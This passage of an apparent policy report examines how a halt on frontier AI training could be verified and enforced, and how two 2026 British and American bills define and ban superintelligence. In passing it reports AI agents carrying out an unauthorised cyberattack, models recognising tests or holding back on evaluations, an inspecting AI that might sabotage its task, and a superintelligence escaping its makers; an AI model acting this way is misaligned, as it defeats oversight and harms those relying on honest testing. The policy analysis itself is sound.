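To avoid switching everything off, inspectors need to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much more data traffic between chips than running one does, so slow network cables would allow a site to run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also rerun some of the work that a site declares and compare the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report that Scher co-authored, concludes that checking AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort, even under pessimistic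 assumptions about technology and politics. One scheme in the report requires special hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Until such tools exist, the draft relies on inspectors who are physically present.

Some people working on these tools doubt that inspectors could rely on a model's total training FLOP, or on the share of computing that goes into training, without looking at the work in more detail (see the forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*). More detailed inspections reveal more of a company's or an army's secrets, which makes the agreement harder to negotiate.

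### Finding the chips that already exist

All this applies to chips whose location inspectors know. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking of a halt into three jobs: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if the limits have to be lowered. New chips are easy to track because so few factories can make them, and in the worst case governments could stop production. The search for hidden chips fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Koopmanschap has co-written a proposal for a pause, so this finding does not come from opponents of a halt.

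They cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites and, unlike a government, couldn't demand records.

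How much a hidden site matters depends on its size. The times in this table use the same assumptions as the 16-chip example, and the last column shows what Scher and colleagues expect.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | Probably fairly easy |
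| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Challenging |

Satellites alone can't enforce the draft's limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s, about 0.005 per cent of the world's stock, could break the ban on large training runs in just over three weeks. In eight months, a site just under 10 megawatts could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, the scale at which California's SB 1047 would have begun to apply.

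Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reporting with sales records from chip makers, electricity data, interviews with technicians, searches, and rewards for surrendering chips. Smuggling makes the sales records less useful, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their timetable is also inconsistent. The agreement gives each state 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix they expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years.

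### Secret state projects

A government that wanted to cheat could falsify the records and protect the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much, so a state might be able to power such a site secretly, without drawing on the public grid.

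A state might also hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably miss an underwater site except in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and small robot submarines look more promising, especially if the parties agree to host them where such sites could be built. No single method is enough, so inspectors would need several that make up for each other's weaknesses. Data centres in mines would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a state could disguise their construction as ordinary mining. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that inspectors would have difficulty with well-hidden sites with strong security.

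Chips also need less power every year for the same amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for five years, the power draw of a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would fall from 130 megawatts to about 12, close to the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. To prevent this, the draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips.

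Scher and colleagues admit that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a state sabotages its own search. Their main answer is that a large secret project needs many researchers, builders and suppliers, some of whom may fear superintelligence. The draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and protect their families. This is a good answer for a project with 100,000 chips, but much weaker for one with 1,000 chips and a few dozen loyal employees.

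### When dangerous training needs fewer chips

A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is useful only as long as dangerous systems need more than that to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3-fold each year as researchers find better training methods. At that rate, a capability that requires 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would require only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, an amount that needs no permission, in about 4.2 years. If the fall were 6-fold a year, this would happen in about 2.6 years.

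The chip limit would also have to fall to keep the same level of capability out of reach. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Inspectors would then be looking for hardware that fits in a backpack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

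Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about 7-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

A violator could also spread training over many small sites. Sixteen sites with 16 H100s each, roughly $8 million worth of chips in total, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months if slow connections between them caused no delay. This would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but each site would look lawful from outside. The draft therefore bans research into training across scattered sites and limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to make such training harder.

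A monitored data centre could also be part of such a network if its operator smuggled data past the inspectors. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors can tolerate small leaks. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years, and the connection would be too slow for the usual kind of shared training. This argument is convincing for sites that inspectors control, but it doesn't apply to sites they have not found.

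### The ban on research

The chip limits can stay effective only if training methods stop improving, so the draft bans research that would make general AI systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. Inspectors would also find it the hardest part of the draft to check.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took fewer than 8 H100s to develop, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". They also fall below the draft agreement's limits, which let anyone own up to 16 chips without monitoring and use up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. A researcher could therefore break the research ban while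 obeying every limit on chips and training.

Scher also gives reasons to think a ban on research could work. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help only at large scale, so a secret project would need more chips to test its ideas. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, and most of them would rather keep a legal job than risk prison. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

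If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the example would become at least 42, so a ban may be worth having even if inspectors can barely enforce it. However, Scher calls his figures speculative. The people who ignored the ban might be unusually able or have government backing, in which case progress would slow by less than the head count suggests.

To enforce the ban, Scher lists 28 mechanisms, including some that are not ready and some that he thinks may prove undesirable. For secret projects, he prioritizes whistleblowers. One model is the American financial regulator's reward scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other options include international search warrants, interviews with researchers, and sting operations. For known AI companies, he suggests resident auditors, like those at American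 nuclear power plants, and software that scans a company's code for forbidden research.

Scher notes that someone would have to make sure the AI doing the scanning is competent, can't be tricked, and isn't trying to sabotage the inspection. Whether it is trying to sabotage the inspection is a question about alignment. That question is easier to answer for a modest existing model than for a superintelligence, and human auditors can check a sample of the model's work, but a halt that relied heavily on such tools would still face the problem of verifying alignment from step 1.

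AI that does research also makes the ban harder to enforce. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. Copies of a model are harder to find than human researchers and don't become whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues wrote that models as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence by doing such research. They warned that this monitoring becomes harder the longer governments wait.

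Finally, someone has to decide which research is forbidden. A better method for training a medical model may also improve a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the technical body, which can change what the ban covers. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* favours a halt because a halt leaves less to judgement. That is true of the chip limits, but the research ban needs about as much judgement as a licensing system.

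### Sanctions and force

When inspectors find a violation, the draft first calls for measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a state may sabotage the project through hacking, seize the chips, or destroy the data centre in a military strike. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

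These measures would also apply to states that never joined or have left. A state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove that a project exists but not what it was for. A state could act on what it considers credible evidence, and the coalition's Executive Council would review the decision afterwards. The state could be mistaken, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that nobody ever found.

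The draft agreement would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which can't order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site unless both agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives a state no right to refuse one. No state has ever requested such an inspection under the convention.

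A refusal would still make the other side suspicious. Each country would also run its own intelligence operation and receive everything the technical body learned. But if American spies became convinced that China was cheating, the United States could only leave the agreement, apply sanctions, or attack a nuclear power. The draft asks states not to retaliate against a justified strike, but they can't be relied on to comply.

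A state that cheated openly could also move very fast. The draft leaves chips in use, so a state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run the same day, and a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues considered having all AI chips destroyed to slow such a violator, but they decided that the benefits of keeping the chips were worth the risk. They mention a compromise in which each side could permanently shut down the other's chips remotely. This would make cheating much less attractive, but the draft does not include it, and neither government has an obvious reason to trust it.

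Ali Dasdan argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a working paper written with AI assistance, that states would not keep to a halt because each gains by continuing AI development no matter what the others do. He says that AI lacks the conditions that helped control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because its civilian and military uses are inseparable, violations are impossible to verify, and newcomers can easily enter. The last two claims are too sweeping for frontier training in 2026, which still depends on a handful of chip factories, but they fit small-scale research quite well.

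Scher and colleagues reject his premise. They think a race to superintelligence has no winner, so a state that understood the danger would see nothing to gain from cheating. This may be true, but inspection matters most when a government does not believe it. A leader who thinks his own scientists can control a superintelligence has a strong reason to cheat, and it is hard to prove him wrong without an agreed way to verify alignment.

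### Surveillance and political power

Even if these measures worked, they would give governments considerable power over people. Under the draft, governments would track where certain researchers work, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Scher's list adds monitoring software on employees' computers and lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable. *AI pause will likely backfire* warned that enforcing a ban could lead to permanent tyranny.

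Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the agreement, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse for freedom. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. They also argue that narrow powers, international control and openness would limit abuse.

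This reply is strongest against people who expect alignment to succeed, and MIRI does not expect that. It also compares the agreement only with an unregulated race. A legislator could instead choose strict licensing, which would involve less surveillance than a worldwide ban on research.

A halt becomes more intrusive as inspectors have to watch more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the company staff would resemble the controls on people with access to nuclear secrets, but watching everyone with basic knowledge would require a surveillance state. Governments can keep to the smaller group if the research ban works, but will feel pressure to watch more people if some evade it. A legislature that supports a halt can guard against this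 by specifying in the law who may be watched and requiring a new vote to expand that group.

### From models to states

A halt moves much of the verification problem from models to states. A state that wants to cheat, like a model that recognises tests, can learn what inspectors look for and comply wherever they look. Even many clean inspections would not rule out a secret site elsewhere.

Governments have decades of practice at detecting each other's violations of arms treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some. This record is encouraging, but it excludes any violations that were never discovered. Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than a research group with eight AI chips.

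Bans on nuclear testing were also hard to verify. Around 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections created opportunities for spying. As War on the Rocks recounts, each government had to make a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. They failed to agree, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. Negotiators on AI could similarly agree to limit large training runs and leave small-scale research alone. Such an agreement would be much easier to check, but improving methods would gradually undermine it.

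Both sides of the debate sometimes apply a double standard. Some critics dismiss a halt because a few chips might escape detection, yet accept "good enough" evidence that a model is aligned. Supporters who reject such evidence for models sometimes accept it as proof that states are complying. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", but no inspection system can completely rule one out.

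Supporters of a halt can defend holding alignment checks to a somewhat stricter standard than inspections for secret projects. A misaligned superintelligence already exists by the time a regulator mistakenly approves it, whereas a secret project that inspectors miss still has to build one with limited chips and staff, which gives them more chances to catch it. They get more of these chances if the project starts further from success, so supporters have a reason to want a halt early.

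A halt on large-scale training passes step 4 reasonably well if governments invest in inspection and the United States and China both want it to work. The evidence doesn't show that the research ban also passes, and without that ban the limits on training lose their value within a few years. An adviser can ask the sponsors of any halt how small a secret project could be and still be dangerous, and how small a project their inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues can estimate only the second size. They say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so even a halt that never tests a model for alignment depends on a guess about what models can do.

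## How two bills of 2026 define the superintelligence they would ban

Two bills of September 2026 would ban dangerous AI abilities directly, so that legislators don't have to guess what scale of training is dangerous. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September.

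Both bills would ban a superintelligence even if it were perfectly aligned. An inspector would therefore have to determine what a system can do, but not which aims it pursues. Capabilities are easier to determine than aims, but the inspector would still have to assess the model, and the result would depend heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence.

### Whether a model of 2026 is already a superintelligence

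ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the authorities (the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced, though other clauses may have changed since the draft.

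The British definition does not mention intelligence. It would exclude a system that outdid every scientist at research but could not get past the authorities, and it might include a narrow hacking system. It also depends on the country's defences, so the same system could stop counting as a superintelligence if the police and intelligence services became better at stopping it.

The American definition compares AI with people, and its sponsors have already revised it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across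 most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

Neither summary specifies whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist. Leading chatbots of 2026 do at least as well as an average adult at translating, programming, summarising documents and many other written tasks. That is a broad range by any ordinary reading, so the wording of 3 September could have banned models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the bill's full text, so they could still narrow the definition.

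OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably falls outside the later wording, but that depends on what counts as a "domain". A leading model may already exceed most people in most school subjects, but it probably doesn't in most occupations if those include the parts that take months to learn on the job. A court would have to choose between these readings, and prison sentences could depend on its choice.

Today's models are less likely to fall under the British wording. OpenAI's agents attacked a company, Hugging Face, and got past its defences, but the bill concerns state authorities and serious damage to national security. The word "circumvent" is easy to satisfy, since even a burglar who evades the police has circumvented them, so whether a model meets the definition depends mostly on "serious damage". A model that could break into a power grid's control systems and shut the grid down might qualify.

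ControlAI had earlier promoted a stricter definition in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which described superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three autonomously. A system that only helped human hackers to evade the intelligence services would fall outside that definition but might fall under the bill's.

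### Establishing an ability before the system exists

Even if a definition is perfectly worded, someone has to show that a particular system meets it. An inspector cannot let a system attack the British armed forces to see whether it could defeat them. The inspector would have to set smaller tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a ministry's network, and infer the answer from the results.

If the system succeeds, the inspector knows it has the ability, but failure is less conclusive because the testers may have asked badly or the system may have held back, as Astra could when testers told it to. A ban on an ability is therefore hard to verify for some of the same reasons as a ban on misalignment.

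Testing may also come too late, because testers can examine only a system that exists, and the sponsors fear that a superintelligence could escape its makers as soon as they build it. MIRI's drafters therefore settled for limiting computation.

Both bills try to deal with this by restricting things that come before superintelligence. The British draft calls them precursors and divides them into resources, skills and "accelerants".

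### The British powers over precursors

Computing power is the only resource that ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to list as a precursor. Designated suppliers would record who gets it, how much they get and, as far as the supplier knows, what they want it for. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power a developer may use, although this is what inspectors can measure most easily. Its bans apply to skills and research, which inspectors would have to judge.

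The draft lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if a system can use them without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering material that teaches these skills out of the training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward them. A developer that ignored the precautions without a reasonable excuse would face a fine. Deliberate work to produce a "material improvement" in one of the skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, for which the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

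An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, based on the evidence reasonably available at the time. This makes testing easier, because an expert can compare a new model with the previous one on hacking tasks, as developers already do, without having to decide whether either could overpower the state.

However, a model that becomes better at programming will usually become better at hacking too. The precautions would have to cover abilities that carry over in this way, although the burden on a developer must be proportionate to the risk. If the Home Secretary wrote strict precautions, they could hold back a programming assistant that nobody would call superintelligent, while looser ones could let hacking ability keep rising as a by-product of ordinary progress.

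The only accelerant the draft names is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work and no person approves their aims and methods before each main stage. Such research would also carry a sentence of up to life, and a developer could not use beneficial intent as a defence. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to repair alignment failures chose their own training methods, so the same experiment would probably be a crime in Britain under the draft. A legislator may want to exempt such alignment research, but agents that can repair a model by themselves can probably also make it more capable.

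To convict a developer, prosecutors would have to prove intent or recklessness. The draft makes recklessness easier to prove, because a court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill. The Home Secretary could act on less evidence than a court. An emergency direction could stop the work for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law, if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could renew the direction after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons.

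Inspectors could also test a system without letting the developer watch or keep the questions. This power is sensible because companies would find it harder to train a model to pass. But even without the company's help, a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions provide "a reasonable degree of assurance", and review that explanation at least every six months. California's SB 1047 at first demanded similar assurance from developers. Moving the duty to a minister makes someone outside the company answer for the judgement, but it doesn't give the minister a better test. (The draft also needs proofreading. Its clause on fines for ignoring the precautions cites subsection 13(7), but the offence is in 13(9).)

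### The American pause and the traits it adds to the ban

Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the ban would cover owning or funding such systems as well as building them.

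This list of precursors could cover many more systems than the definition of superintelligence does. Practically any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and OpenAI's agents have already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That requires someone to decide how much capacity for deception is too much and then measure it. The list could therefore bring existing systems under the ban, which a legislator might not expect from the phrase "ban on superintelligence".

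The pause is simpler to enforce. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> integer or floating-point operations, ten times the scale at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market.

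Inspectors could enforce this without testing any model, but a rule that isn't based on what models do will also stop some useful work. As The Standard describes it, the pause would prevent a developer from fixing a fault in a large model already in use by retraining it. It would also not cover a dangerous system that took fewer operations to train. The ban on precursor characteristics might cover that system, but only if someone discovered what it could do.

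The end of the pause depends on an administrative step, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or fill them quickly and have it issue weak rules. Once the pause ended, companies would submit plans before development and seek approval before deployment. This licensing system would replace the halt on advanced AI, and only superintelligence and its precursors would remain banned. For each application, officials would have to decide whether the planned system fell under that ban.

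A legislature that defines the ban by ability still has to test AI systems. Both bills define superintelligence mainly to state what the sponsors want to prevent, and day-to-day enforcement depends on the precursor rules or the pause. The American threshold is easier to apply than the British rules on skills, but the British rules match the danger more closely if the tests work.

### Penalties and the duty to seek a treaty

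The British penalties below come from ControlAI's draft, and the American ones from the sponsors' summary and press reports.

| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Up to life | Up to 20 years, for company decision-makers and people outside companies who recklessly break certain provisions |
| Companies | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forced dissolution and forfeiture of assets |
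| Employees who do not make decisions | The same offences, with a defence for those who could not have known and took all reasonable steps | 10-year ban from the AI industry |
| The system itself | Forfeiture and usually destruction of weights, data and hardware | Destruction of any superintelligence under the department's supervision |

Sanders and Casar call their penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would have to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

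Vague definitions do more harm when penalties are severe. An engineer who risks life imprisonment needs to know in advance which improvement is "material", and may avoid lawful work if nobody can say. Courts also tend to read unclear criminal laws narrowly, so a very broad ban could be weaker than its sponsors expect.

Neither country can stop superintelligence alone. The British offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, or where someone there directs it in a way that meets the same test. They could cover London-based Google DeepMind, but not a company that does all its work in California or China. ControlAI's draft would therefore make the Home Secretary seek a worldwide ban and arrange at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months. Sobel also wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The American bill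 would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and to use export controls against development abroad. Neither bill requires these efforts to succeed before its domestic ban applies.

### Reception in Britain

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported, on the day Sobel introduced the bill, that the British government will not back it but is "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. In an answer to Parliament in December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He pointed to the AI Security Institute's work in gathering evidence.

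Uncertainty is a fair reason not to impose a life sentence that depends on a disputed definition, but a weaker reason to reject the bill's monitoring of computing power, which would help the government find out what developers are doing. The Cabinet Office objected to the shutdown power on the grounds that action in Britain does not stop development elsewhere. That objection also applies to the bill, and the duty to seek a treaty answers it only if other countries respond.

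Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Coalition members do not necessarily support his bill. Parliament listed its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November 2026, but a listed debate may not take place. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills, such as Sobel's, very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

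### Prospects in Congress

The American bill has support from some employees of the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" when superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, who works as a software engineer for Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

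President Trump opposes the bill's aim. He told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If officials comply, the government will refer to AI in general by the same term the bill uses for what it would ban.

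The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in early November. After Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Unless both chambers pass the bills before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

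A Democratic Congress would not necessarily pass the two bills. As of 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's work on AI would take, and cited a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

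## What evidence could end a halt, and the charge that none could

Both bills would ban even an aligned superintelligence, so no discovery about alignment would lift either ban; only a new law could. Many other supporters of a halt describe it as temporary and name an exit condition, the finding or event that would end it. Some critics suspect that no evidence would satisfy these supporters and that the halt would be permanent.

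### The Superintelligence Statement

The exit condition with the most public support is in the Superintelligence Statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

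Hardin (2026) quotes the Statement, a single sentence, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, with the ban "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A government could therefore keep the ban after both conditions were met without going against the Statement.

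The signatories disagree about what they signed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, so on his reading the halt could end. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. Ordinary tools such as kitchen knives don't meet that standard. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the halt would be permanent.

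The Statement doesn't specify who would declare a consensus, which scientists count, or what they have to agree on. If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, they would agree completely, but AI development would still look reckless. An exit condition based on consensus therefore needs a maximum acceptable risk as well as a required level of agreement. The scientists would also need evidence to base their agreement on, so this condition doesn't remove the need for a way to verify alignment.

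Public buy-in is easier to measure. In a national poll the institute released with the Statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone outside that 5 per cent as an opponent, including people with no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is more useful, but it measures support for waiting, not how many of these people would approve once the scientists had agreed, or what people in other countries would want.

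### The conditions in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions that are more specific than the Statement's, but leave the details open to debate. The table compares both sets. The draft's Executive Council would presumably decide when to lift the restrictions, since it governs the agreement.

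| Condition | Who would decide | Possible evidence | Could people gather it during a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus (Statement) | Nobody named | Surveys, or a formal review | Yes, if there are results to agree on |
| Strong public buy-in (Statement) | Nobody named | Polls or votes | Yes |
| A years-long record of solving alignment problems (MIRI draft) | Executive Council | Faults that researchers fixed and that did not return | Yes, but only on permitted models |
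| Consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work (MIRI draft) | Executive Council, relying on scientists | Methods that keep working as models get stronger | Only partly |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation (MIRI draft) | Executive Council | Inspection records | Yes |
| A globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution (MIRI draft) | Executive Council | The project's rules and the inspectors' access | The rules yes, its results no |

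The Council's first two members, the United States and China, could each presumably block an end to the halt, and the one that expected to lose the next race would have a motive to do so. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before they lift the restrictions. These are serious problems, but they could take a long time to deal with, as unemployment already has. Each extra condition also gives states a reason to keep the halt that is unrelated to AI alignment.

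A more basic difficulty is that evidence gathered during a halt would come from the wrong systems. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Their limits would leave researchers only existing models and fairly small new ones to study. Researchers could build a long record of solving problems, but mostly the easier ones. The monitored project could supply the missing evidence by eventually building stronger systems, but it would have to start before that evidence existed.

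Some people who share the fear of misaligned AI object that a research ban would delay the end of a halt, because stronger models are more useful as research assistants and are also what alignment researchers most need to study. One possible answer is an exception that lets researchers who have run out of useful small experiments apply for more computing power. An independent panel would check that no smaller experiment would do, then judge whether the proposed one was well enough contained, as with OpenAI's proposed safety case before training.

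AI systems might also do much of the alignment research, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". Early general AI might not solve the problems quickly, and building more capable AI to help would be more dangerous. The AI doing the research would also have to be aligned, or at least under control. These are good reasons not to schedule the end of a halt around automated research, but they don't justify rejecting a result that other people have checked.

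Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer an agreement that permits a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later. They also acknowledge that a halt could end without any condition being met. Leaders who feared that a secret project was close to success might decide that abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves was the smaller risk.

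### The critics' case

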